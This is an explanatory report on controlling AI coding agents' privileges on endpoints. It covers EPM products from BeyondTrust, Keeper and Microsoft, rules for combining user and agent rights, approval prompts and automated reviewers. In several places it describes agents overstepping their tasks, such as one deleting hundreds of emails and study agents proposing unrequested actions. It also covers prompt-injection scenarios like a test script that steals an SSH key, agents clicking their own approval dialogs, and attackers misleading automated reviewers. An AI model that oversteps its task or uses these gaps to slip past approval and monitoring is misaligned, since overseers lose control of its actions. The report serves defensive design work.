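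An agent can still do damage without administrator rights. BeyondTrust's article on AI coworkers describes an agent that managed someone's email and deleted hundreds of messages after it lost track of its earlier constraints. BeyondTrust uses the case to argue for limiting privileges, but deleting a user's own email takes no administrator rights, so lowering the agent's token would not have helped.

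Administrator rights on the laptop also make no difference to an agent's connections to online services, which can rely on access that the user has delegated to the agent. Lagonsin reports that for 85% of the coding-agent users in BeyondTrust's sample, the agent used at least one server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Those users had an average of 4.35 servers each.

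### BeyondTrust's separate product for agents

BeyondTrust has since released AI Agent Security, a module that addresses this remaining risk. BeyondTrust (2026) announced it on 30 June as a private beta, with general release planned for autumn, initially as an add-on to EPM. Lagonsin reported its release on 23 October. In June the company promised support for Windows, macOS, Linux and containers, but Lagonsin mentions only Windows and macOS, so organisations with Linux workstations should confirm support before they buy.

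The module is designed to separate an agent's actions from a person's and check each action against policy before it happens. If an agent needs more privilege, the module can grant temporary access or send the request to a human for approval. According to the June announcement, administrators can also restrict which MCP servers an agent may connect to, and approved agents do not inherit the user's full credentials by default.

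The module also records which skills an agent uses. Skills are packaged instructions that an agent can load for particular kinds of work. BeyondTrust's researchers found that about half of skill installations came bundled in code repositories, so a developer who downloads a repository may add instructions to an agent without meaning to.

BeyondTrust treats agents in this module as a new category of non-human identity, but its EPM guide says that EPM does not give an AI tool a separate security identity. The statements are compatible because they concern different products, and they may also use "identity" in different senses. Neither the announcement nor Lagonsin's report mentions a separate operating-system account, so the new identity may exist only in BeyondTrust's own platform. In that case, the agent's process would still run with the user's token, and the operating system would allow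 any file access that the module failed to intercept.

These descriptions come from an announcement and a news report rather than technical documentation, so they show only what BeyondTrust intends the module to do. They include no test results and do not explain how the module would determine whether the agent or the user typed a command in the user's own terminal. BeyondTrust's researchers measured how much agents do on endpoints, but not how many unwanted actions the module stops.

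## Deciding each request by the agent's own policy

Lowering the privileges of an agent's process token restricts everything the agent does in the same way. It can't let the agent run a project's tests but stop it from reading the developer's private key, because neither action needs administrator rights. To treat the two differently, an organisation needs an agent policy that decides each request separately. Before writing it, the organisation has to settle how the policy's decisions combine with the user's rights.

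### Three decision rules

Let r be an agent request. U(r) means that the user may do r, including anything the user can get by answering a prompt. A(r) means that the agent policy allows r. The software could decide r in three ways:

- U alone: the agent may do whatever its user may do. This is inheritance, the default.
- U and A: the agent may do r only if the user may do it and the agent policy also allows it.
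- A alone: the agent policy decides, whatever the user's rights are.

Suppose an administrator's coding agent tries to run the project's tests, read the administrator's private SSH key and install a system package. A standard user's agent at the same company tries to install a driver for a debugging device. The agent policy allows the tests but not the key or the package. It also allows the driver, because the hardware team needs it. The policy's author applied the driver rule to all users, assuming that everyone with such a device was an administrator.

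| Request | U(r) | A(r) | U alone | U and A | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's agent runs the project's tests | yes | yes | allow | allow | allow |
| Administrator's agent reads a private key | yes | no | allow | block | block |
| Administrator's agent installs a system package | yes | no | allow | block | block |
| Standard user's agent installs a driver | no | yes | block | block | allow |

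Under U alone, the agent gets the key and the package, which is the reason for having an agent policy. The other two rules differ only in the last row. Under A alone, a standard user who can't install the driver can get it installed by asking the agent.

Mistakes in the agent policy also do less harm under U and A. If the policy is too generous, the agent gets at most the rights it would have inherited anyway. Under A alone, the same mistake gives new rights to everyone who can start the agent.

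The operating system itself applies U to most requests. If the user can't open a file, Windows refuses the agent too, even if the agent policy allows it. Elevation is the exception, because the EPM software supplies the extra rights. According to Keeper's *Policy Types*, Keeper's software runs every elevated program through a temporary service account. Microsoft Intune usually runs elevated programs under a virtual account. The elevated program then no longer has the user's token, so U applies only if the EPM software checks it. Elevation rules therefore deserve the most attention when setting up or judging an agent policy.

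### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the danger of checking only a program's own permissions in *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer, which many customers used at once. The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The overwrite succeeded because the compiler had permission to change that file, even though the user did not.

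Hardy's compiler acted for the user with authority that didn't come from the user, and the operating system checked only whether the compiler had that authority. An agent under A alone is in the same position but is much easier to misuse, because the standard user in the table can simply ask for the driver, without any trick with file names.

U and A prevents this because it blocks the request whenever the user lacks the right. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends this rule for any agent that does a task for one person. The agent has its own identity, each request also carries the person's identity, and the logs show both names.

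For an agent that does a job for the whole business, Thakker recommends something closer to A alone. His example, an agent that sorts support tickets for all customers, doesn't belong to any one employee, so it runs under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and to change only routing and labels. This makes sense on a server, where there may be no initiating user whose rights could set a limit, but on a laptop there almost always is such a user.

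When an outsider misuses the agent, only A can block the request. If text on a web page leads an administrator's agent to run a command, U(r) still reflects the administrator's rights, not the page author's. The agent policy therefore has to be narrow. In the Help Net Security interview, Thakker prefers a list of permitted commands to a list of forbidden ones, because a coding agent will find a command that nobody thought to forbid. His list permits the project's build, test and formatting tools, read-only Git commands, and edits inside the repository. Anything else needs a person's approval. He also forbids the agent from changing its own policy or configuration, since it could otherwise remove the other restrictions.

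### Microsoft's limit on agents

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page for preview features in Windows, sets out the principle that an agent must not have permissions beyond those of the user who started it, "including administrative rights". In the notation above, the agent may get r only if U(r) holds. Inheriting the user's rights would satisfy that condition, but the same principle also requires least privilege, with rights that are granular, specific and time-limited, so the two requirements together amount to U and A.

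In October 2026, Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions, which give an agent only the authority that an approved task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions*. Organisation-wide policies stop the agent from obtaining authority its user lacks. According to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, the agent starts with no standing permissions, so an agent that analyses accounting documents would not get access to everything its user can open. The user's own access stays the same.

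Microsoft also announced a way to reduce an agent's permissions during a task. In an example from Help Net Security, an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and tries to do something unrelated. The system could then remove the agent's permission to approve expenses while still letting it review them. These sources describe an announcement, so they establish what Microsoft intends but not how well the feature works on a laptop.

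*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, describes a similar design in more detail. An organisation writes a template of permissions for each type of task. When a task starts, the software keeps only the permissions in the template that both the initiating user and the agent service also have, then applies any further limits set by the resource owners. The remaining permissions are the most the agent can have during the task. It can ask for less, but if it needs more, someone has to authorise a new task.

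In Silverlock's model, some events also lower the ceiling for the rest of the task. When an agent reads protected data, for example, the software can remove its access to external destinations before giving it the data. A then depends on what the agent has already done as well as on the request. This helps against prompt injection, because reading a secret and contacting an outside server may each be harmless, but doing both in the same task can leak the secret. A rule that considers only the user, the program and the time of day can't take the earlier read into account.

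### Approved elevations for a standard user's agent

EPM software often lets a standard user run an installer with administrator rights after someone approves the request. It is less clear whether the user's agent can receive the same approval without breaking Microsoft's principle.

Before the approval, U(r) is false, because the user can't get the right just by answering a prompt. If an administrator approves the driver for the user, U(r) becomes true for that driver for a limited time. The agent can then install it under U and A if the agent policy allows it. If the administrator approves the driver only for the agent, the agent has a right that its user lacks. The Windows principle, as Microsoft words it, rules that out.

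Microsoft uses a looser rule for agents in Entra, its identity service. According to Microsoft, an agent can have any permission that an ordinary user can approve, and an administrator can deliberately give it others within set limits. An approved elevation would satisfy this rule.

The stricter version is safer for endpoints, and it needn't stop useful work. An approver can ask whether they would approve the same installer if the user had requested it directly. If so, approving the agent's request gives the user nothing they couldn't already have had. Otherwise, the user may be trying to use the agent to get something they couldn't get themselves. Software could automate much of this by checking the user's elevation rules and then the agent's.

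### Keeper's three policy types

Keeper Security introduced three policy types for agents in release 2.0 of its EPM software. They apply to different stages of an agent's work:

- An Agentic AI policy decides whether the agent may run at all.
- An Agentic Access policy decides what a running agent may do.
- An Agentic Privilege Elevation policy decides whether the agent may obtain administrator or root rights.

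When a developer starts Cursor, for example, the privilege management software first applies the Agentic AI policy to Cursor. When Cursor's agent starts Git, the software applies the Agentic Access policy. If the agent later starts an installer that needs administrator rights, the software applies the elevation policy. At each stage, the policy can allow or deny the request, or hold it until someone gives a reason, passes multi-factor authentication or approves it.

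Keeper's descriptions of the middle type differ. Its *Policy* says this type manages agents' access to files, while *Policies* says it controls the child processes an agent launches, such as Git. *Agentic AI Access Policy* includes both, along with command-line operations and protected resources. These descriptions are compatible if the product does all of this, but a buyer who mainly wants to protect files should ask for a demonstration of the file controls.

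According to Keeper, the software determines the type of each endpoint event and evaluates only policies of that type, so a file access policy never blocks an elevation. Keeper has separate types for elevation by users and by agents. If the software treats an agent's request only as the agent type, it never checks the user's own elevation rules. The decision would then depend on A alone, at the point where the operating system no longer applies U.

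Keeper may combine the two types in some other way. A pre-release policy in Keeper's *Agentic AI Governance* has an `agenticOverlay` setting, which could mean that the agent's rules apply on top of the user's. An administrator can test this by denying an installer to a standard test user, allowing it for agents, and asking that user's agent to run it. If the installer runs with administrator rights, the product is applying the agent's rules alone. The administrator should then limit each agent elevation rule to users who could elevate the same program themselves.

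### One policy, field by field

Keeper publishes an example of an Agentic Access policy in JSON, a text format for structured data. These are the fields that determine what it does:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `Status` | monitor | Record matching requests without blocking them |
| `Operator` | And | Require every check in the policy to pass |
| `UserCheck` | `*` | Cover all users |
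| `MachineCheck` | one collection | Cover only the computers in that group |
| `ApplicationCheck` | `*` | Cover all applications |
| `DayCheck`, `DateCheck`, `TimeCheck` | empty | Apply at any time |
| `SubProcessCheck` | `*` | Cover every program the agent starts |
| `minAiLikelihoodPercent` | 90 | Cover only programs with a score of at least 90 |
| `OnSuccess` | ALLOW | Let a matching request through |
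| `OnFailure` | empty | Take no action if a check fails |

The policy has seven checks, for the user, computer, application, date, time, day and certificate. It joins them with And, so it matches only if all seven pass. In this example, only the computer check restricts anything.

In `OnSuccess`, "success" means that the request matched the policy, not that the request is safe, so a policy meant to block something needs DENY there. The published example has ALLOW there and is also in monitor mode, and either setting alone would keep it from blocking anything. An administrator who copies it and changes only the status to enforce will have a policy that approves everything it matches.

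`OnFailure` needs similar care. Keeper's pre-release policy had a deny command in this field, set a minimum score of 50, and required operator approval for matching requests. It covered all users and applications, so the checks would rarely fail. But if someone narrowed it to developers and kept the deny command, a request from the finance department would fail the user check, and the policy might block that request even though it was meant only for developers. Leaving the field empty, as in the current example, is safer when several policies apply to the same computer.

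The likelihood score measures how likely the program is to be an agent, not how dangerous its request is. A program that is certainly an agent may be doing something harmless, such as listing a folder. Keeper Security also gives each agent action a risk score from 0 to 100, using signals such as its privilege level and the sensitivity of the resource. If the risk score works well, it is a better basis for deciding whether to allow or hold a request, and the likelihood score is better suited to deciding whether the agent policy should cover the program.

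Keeper Security's matching example for elevation runs in enforce mode and requires operator approval, again for all users and for scores of at least 90. "Operator" probably means the person at the endpoint, since Keeper describes end-user approval in similar words and has a separate control for administrators. If so, a standard user could approve their own agent's elevation. According to Keeper, ordinary elevation policies don't offer end-user approval, so the user could get administrator rights more easily through the agent than by asking directly. An organisation that follows Microsoft's principle should require administrator approval here, or apply the example only to users who can already elevate the program.

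The elevation example's notification message also needs rewriting. It tells the user that the policy is in monitor mode, although the policy is enforcing.

Keeper says policy changes reach endpoints within about 30 minutes. The software stores a copy of the policy on each endpoint and evaluates it there, so allow and deny decisions also work offline, but MFA and administrator approval need a connection.

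### Programs that score below the minimum

If a program scores 89, the example policy does not apply to it. Unless another agent policy covers the program, the system decides its requests under the user's ordinary rules alone, and the result is U. If the program is in fact an agent, it therefore gets its user's full rights instead of a cautious default.

An organisation can reduce this risk by adding a policy with a lower minimum score and a milder response. For example, it could hold sensitive requests from programs that score at least 90, and only record those from programs that score at least 50. It can also flag an agent by hand, which adds it to the list that agent policies can target. But a policy may also require a minimum score, so the administrator should check the logs to confirm that the flagged agent matches the policy.

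The minimum score presumably applies only to the agent at the top of the process tree, not to each program it starts. Git doesn't behave much like an agent, so if it also needed a score of 90, a policy meant to cover every subprocess would usually not apply to it.

### Specific rules and wildcards

An agent policy usually needs a general rule and some exceptions. A company might deny agents all subprocesses by default, then allow Git and the project's test runner. This works only if the exceptions take precedence when a request matches both.

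According to Keeper, a more specific policy overrides a more general one, and if two are equally specific, the stricter one applies. The rule that allows Git would therefore override the general denial. But Keeper also says that the software enforces the most restrictive outcome when policies conflict, which, read literally, would block Git. The first explanation is more detailed and appears more than once in Keeper's documentation, so it is probably correct. An administrator can check by enforcing both rules on a test computer and asking the agent to run `git status`.

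It isn't always obvious which policy is more specific. One policy might allow a named developer's agent to run any program, while another denies PowerShell to all agents. The first is more specific about the user, and the second about the program. If the software treats them as equally specific, the denial takes precedence. It is safer to write an exception that names the user, the agent and the program.

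Wildcards can also cover more or less than they seem to. According to Keeper's *Wildcards*, an asterisk in an application path matches any characters, and matching ignores capitalisation on Windows but not on Linux or macOS. A pattern that matches `Build.exe` in any capitalisation on Windows could therefore miss a file on Linux whose name is capitalised differently.

Ordinary file access policies have a larger exception. According to Keeper's *File Access Policy*, a wildcard denial skips programs in protected system folders, so that a careless rule can't disable the computer. On Windows these folders include the Windows directory and Program Files, and on Linux they include `/bin` and `/usr/bin`. They contain PowerShell, the usual Linux shells and often Python, which coding agents rely on, so a rule that appears to deny everything may leave all of them available. Rules that name a path still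 apply in these folders, so an administrator who wants to block PowerShell has to name its path.

If a program has both a file access policy and an elevation policy, Keeper applies only the elevation policy. An organisation that blocks PowerShell with a file access policy may therefore lose that block if it later adds an elevation policy for PowerShell.

### Where software can catch a request

To apply any of these rules, the software has to detect the request before it takes effect. It can do this at four main places, and different facts are available at each.

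| Point | What the check can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Process start | The program, its command line, its user and its process tree | What the program does after it starts |
| File open | The program, the file, and whether the program wants to read or write | Why it wants the file and where the contents go |
| Elevation prompt | The program that wants administrator rights, and the user | Everything that needs no elevation |
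| The agent's tool call | The action the model chose, with its details | What the resulting programs do |

Suppose an attacker adds a line to a project's test script that reads the developer's private key and sends it to a server. The agent then runs the tests. The tool call looks normal because the developer asked the agent to run the tests. The process start also looks normal because it is Python running a test script. No elevation prompt appears. Of the four checks, only the file check can identify the problem, when Python tries to open the key.

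The check at process start can apply the agent policy only once the software has recognised the agent, so slow detection weakens it.

Elevation checks also differ by operating system. According to Keeper, its software intercepts UAC events automatically on Windows, while on macOS and Linux the user starts an elevation request from a system tray icon. An agent in a Linux terminal is more likely to use sudo, which Keeper replaces with its own version and governs through a separate Command Line policy type. An administrator should therefore test whether a sudo command from the agent triggers the agent's elevation policy or only the rules for the user's commands.

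A tool call is a structured instruction, such as "edit this file", that the model sends to the surrounding program, often called the harness, to carry out. A check in the harness doesn't need to trace the process tree, because tool calls come from the model. It would therefore identify a command that the agent types into the developer's own terminal, which a check on processes can't distinguish from the developer's typing.

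According to Silverlock, the harness can distinguish a read from an update and restrict the details that determine how much an action affects. It should refuse any call that the policy doesn't name. It also has to execute exactly the request it checked, because the details could otherwise change between the check and the execution. But one tool call may start a shell script that runs dozens of programs, and the harness doesn't monitor what each of them does. Silverlock therefore adds a check on network traffic, which also covers child processes but often reveals only the traffic's destination. He wants the two checks to fail independently where possible, so that a bug in the harness doesn't also open the network.

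A written instruction to the model cannot replace a check in the harness. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* quotes Microsoft's Nadim Abdo: "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." The harness is outside the model, but on a laptop both the harness and the agent normally run as the user. If the harness's settings are in a file the user can edit, the agent may be able to edit them too. EPM software could protect that file, provided it can block the agent without locking out the user.

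### Whether file rules can separate the agent from its user

Keeper's ordinary file access policies work in two ways, and only the one used for programs can distinguish an agent from its user. When someone or something tries to run a program, Keeper intercepts the request and can then check the process tree to find out whether an agent is responsible.

For other files, such as documents and configuration files, Keeper says the software adds an explicit entry to the file's access list for each user the policy covers. When an approver grants a user access, the software changes that user's entry to allow reading and writing.

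This method can't distinguish an agent from its user when the agent runs in the user's account, because the agent's process token has the same user identifier as the user's other programs. Suppose a policy blocks an employee named Ana, and therefore her agent, from a file of customer records. Ana requests access to check one record, and an administrator approves. The approval lasts four hours by default, and during that time her agent can also read and change the file, although nobody approved the agent.

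On Linux, Keeper says that Ana can open the file regardless of the policy if she belongs to a group that already has access to it, and her agent can too.

An access list can distinguish the agent's requests from the user's only if the agent's token differs from the user's. A separate agent account would provide a different token, and so would the restricted SID that Delinea offers, though with the compatibility problems described earlier. Otherwise, the software has to intercept the file request and identify the program that made it.

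Keeper's Agentic Access policies may check an agent's requests separately from its user's rights. Keeper says that the policies control agents' access to sensitive files, and release 2.1.1 extended this control to processes that agents start through WMI. This suggests that the software does more than edit access lists by user, but Keeper's description of the policy type doesn't explain the mechanism. To test it, an administrator can deny agents access to a harmless text file, then open the file in Notepad and ask the agent to read it. If Notepad opens the file and the agent can't, the rule distinguishes between them. The administrator should also compare the file's access list before and after applying the policy, and repeat the test while the user has an approved request for the same file.

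## Holding a request for approval

Some agent requests are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. EPM software can hold such a request until a person approves or denies it. The protection this gives depends mostly on who that person is and how many other requests they must answer.

### What each kind of approval proves

Keeper Security lets an organisation attach four conditions to an agent's elevation request, and they prove different things.

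| Condition | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the user at the machine | Someone at the endpoint pressed Approve | Whether they understood the request |
| Approval by an administrator | A person who didn't start the task agreed | Whether they knew enough about the task |
| One-time code | Someone had access to the user's codes | Whether they read the request |
| Written reason | Someone entered an explanation | Whether the explanation is true |

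The one-time code is a short number that an app, usually on a phone, calculates from a stored secret and the current time. If the app is on a separate device, the code is good evidence that a person, not the agent, answered. If the user keeps the codes in a password manager on the same laptop, an agent that can operate the password manager may be able to get a code.

Approval at the machine has a similar weakness, because an agent that controls the mouse may be able to click the approval button itself. Windows shows its own consent prompt on a desktop that the agent can't reach, but an EPM product may show its dialog on the ordinary desktop, where the agent could click it. An administrator can test for this by telling an agent to approve a harmless request of its own.

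A written reason is useful mainly if someone else reads it. The user may not know why an agent wants a particular installer and may paste in the agent's explanation. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated reviewer that checks Claude Code's actions doesn't see the agent's own messages, because the agent could otherwise talk it into a bad decision. An administrator who reads the agent's explanation doesn't have that protection.

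Administrator approval is the only one of the four that has to involve someone who didn't ask for the task. In an April press release, Keeper Security (2026) announced a central system for these approvals, with approvers assigned by role, escalation paths and time limits. The main drawback is delay, since an agent working overnight may wait for hours.

Every condition in a Keeper policy must be met, so if a policy requires a code and an administrator's approval, the elevation proceeds only after both. Adding a code to the user's approval gives better evidence of who answered, but the decision still depends on one person's judgement. Requiring a written reason along with administrator approval is more useful because it gives the administrator a claim to check.

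### When the user approves the agent's request

If the user can approve the agent's requests, the agent policy allows whatever the user accepts. For an administrator's agent, this is close to having no agent policy, because the user could already click Yes in the Windows consent prompt. The user also has a reason to approve, since they asked for the task and may have to do the work themselves if they refuse.

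A prompt still shows the user an action the agent chose. If a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test and it tries to install a driver, the prompt may be the developer's first chance to notice.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 63.6% said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected, and 67.3% said they are less likely to grant one that doesn't fit the task.

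People also refuse some of these requests in practice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of those that went beyond it.

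However, their answers depended heavily on how helpful the action looked. The task had authorised neither a public post that the user was travelling nor a call to the airport to confirm a flight, yet 88% approved the call and only 21% approved the post. An agent that oversteps while trying to help will often make requests that look helpful, as the call did.

### How often people catch a bad request

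Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most requests are harmless, and a careful person would approve most of them too, so these rates alone don't prove that people are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

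In one experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

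*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a less alarming result. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from agents that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests violated the user's instructions. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55% of the violating requests.

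| Study | Who answered | Bad requests | Share of bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers doing coding work | 1 per session | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 40% |

The differences probably come from the set-ups. Hossain's and Yan's participants had little to do except answer prompts, and bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and saw only one bad request, which is much closer to a developer's normal work. But they weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts with its automated reviewer. A developer protecting their own laptop would probably do better than 13.6%. The drop to 5% suggests habituation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may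 also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

People also become habituated to older kinds of warning. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. In Salerno's survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about agents' permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

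Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%.

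Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. An organisation therefore shouldn't expect a training course on agent risks to fix the problem.

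Users who take less care over approval prompts may still supervise the agent in other ways, though. Wu and colleagues cite usage records showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

People may also treat elevation requests more carefully than other requests. In Salerno's survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root or sudo access. People often overstate their own caution, but this is still a reason to hold elevation requests rather than every command.

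None of these studies tested administrators who approve other people's requests, and the closest evidence comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of these changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same period.

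Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. Reviewing code is also slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt. Even so, administrators may become habituated too.

### What the prompt shows

More informative prompts lead to better decisions. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions, each with 20 volunteers:

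| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The fourth version did better than the third, but with so few volunteers the difference could be due to chance. Even with the fourth version, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description.

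EPM software can provide the exact details of a request, but it usually doesn't know what the user told the agent to do. In one of Hossain's scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoices. The user can't see the problem from a prompt that shows only the program, file and recipient.

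Users can't always judge a request from the command it would run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain the effect of the action (some reports involved both). For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

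An EPM prompt can name the agent, list the programs between the agent and the installer, and give the installer's location, but it can't summarise every script.

Even well-informed people disagree about which agent actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An organisation that uses administrator approval should therefore write down its approval criteria, or decisions will depend partly on who is on duty.

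### How long an approval lasts

An approval can cover a single request or a longer period. Keeper's user approval has a "Don't ask again for N hours" option. A pre-release example from Keeper offered durations of 60 and 240, presumably in minutes. If the administrator omitted the setting, the approval covered only the immediate request. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

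In release 2.1, Keeper Security's software began reusing an approval on Windows across the agent's subprocess executables in the same session, which Keeper calls a "single-approval experience". This helps because a coding agent can start several programs within seconds. The release also fixed the handling of approvals when rapid launches opened several dialogs at once.

The release notes don't define a session or explain whether approval for one action also covers a different one. To find out, an administrator can approve a harmless elevation by an agent, then have the agent elevate another program through a different shell. If no second prompt appears, the first approval also covers actions the user wasn't shown.

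NVIDIA's red team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, considers "allow-once / run-many" inadequate for actions that would break the agent's isolation. It recommends requiring a new approval every time. Its example is `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. The user might approve a legitimate edit to this file, and if that approval persists, a later prompt injection could make the agent add malicious code to the file without asking again, even though the user approved only the first edit.

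Automated reviewers can make this mistake too. An early version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier.

The scope of an approval can matter more than its duration. Approving one signed installer with a fixed hash for four hours is fairly safe, because the installer does much the same thing each time. Approving PowerShell for even ten minutes is much riskier, because the agent can then run any script.

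Users often make approvals too broad when given the choice. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node.js command, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had also allowed any Python command.

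### The cost of asking every time

Suppose a developer's agent produces 120 held requests in an eight-hour day, an interruption every four minutes on average. At 15 seconds each, close to the median for Hossain's conventional prompt, the requests take 30 minutes in total. At 33 seconds each, with Hossain's fourth prompt, they take 66 minutes.

If the requests come from six programs and the developer approves each program for four hours at a time, each program needs two approvals a day. The developer then answers 12 prompts a day, which takes three minutes in total. The other 108 requests go through without review.

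If one of the 120 requests is malicious and is equally likely to be any of them, even a developer who never makes a mistake has only a 10% chance of catching it, because they see just 12. At the 17% success rate that Anthropic measured early in a session, the chance falls below 2%. Asking about all 120 requests would improve the odds, but a developer who catches between 5% and 17% of bad requests would still probably miss it.

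Rules are a better way to reduce the number of held requests. If the agent policy allows 108 routine requests and holds the 12 most unusual ones, the developer still answers only 12 prompts, but a malicious request is much more likely to be one of them. The developer also has time for a better prompt, since 12 decisions at 33 seconds each take less than seven minutes.

NVIDIA's advice to ask the user every time makes sense only alongside rules that decide some requests automatically. Its scheme blocks access to critical files, even if the user approves. It lets the agent read and write in its own workspace without approval, except for configuration files, and allows a few specific operations outside the workspace. Only the remaining requests go to the user.

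Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. In Yan's study, another 35 participants wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for those who decided on everything. This is partly a selection effect, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts. But the group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, leaving most of the decisions for later. This suggests a security team shouldn't rely on users to write the rules.

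Administrators need these rules even more than users do. If 50 developers' agents each produce 12 held requests a day, one administrator has 600 to answer. At 15 seconds each, that takes two and a half hours. Administrator approval is therefore best kept for rare requests with serious consequences, such as installing a driver.

The makers of coding agents have gone further and given most of these decisions to automated reviewers. In OpenAI's illustrative figures for 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 of those and refused seven, and the agent stopped to ask the user in only three cases. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. OpenAI found in its tests that attackers can mislead such reviewers, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes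 changes to production systems.

Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. For developers on those plans, a held elevation request may now be one of the few prompts they see in a day, so they may read it more carefully. They may also approve it because they assume the agent's automated reviewer has already checked it.

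## Giving the agent an account or container of its own

When an agent runs in its user's account, EPM software has to work out which requests come from the agent. If the agent has its own operating-system account or container, its processes start with a different token from the user's, so the operating system can treat the agent and the user differently without tracing where each request came from.

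### Agent accounts in Windows

In late 2025, Microsoft began testing agent accounts with Windows Insiders, people who try early versions of Windows. Each agent gets its own account and works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop that runs alongside the user's. The first agent to use the feature was Copilot Actions, which clicks and types in applications for the user. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* still described agent workspaces as experimental in October 2026.

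An agent account has limited access to the user's folder, such as `C:\Users\Ana`. The agent can request access to six folders within it: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to all six. Later versions ask for the user's consent, and the user can choose to always allow each agent access, be asked every time, or never allow it. The choice seems to cover all six folders together, so Ana would be unable to share Downloads while keeping Documents private.

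Once Ana and her agent have separate accounts, an ordinary access list can distinguish between them. Windows adds the agent's access to the folder's list, where an administrator can see it. Ana's SSH keys are normally in a `.ssh` folder outside the six folders, so the agent can't read them even if nobody has written a rule about keys.

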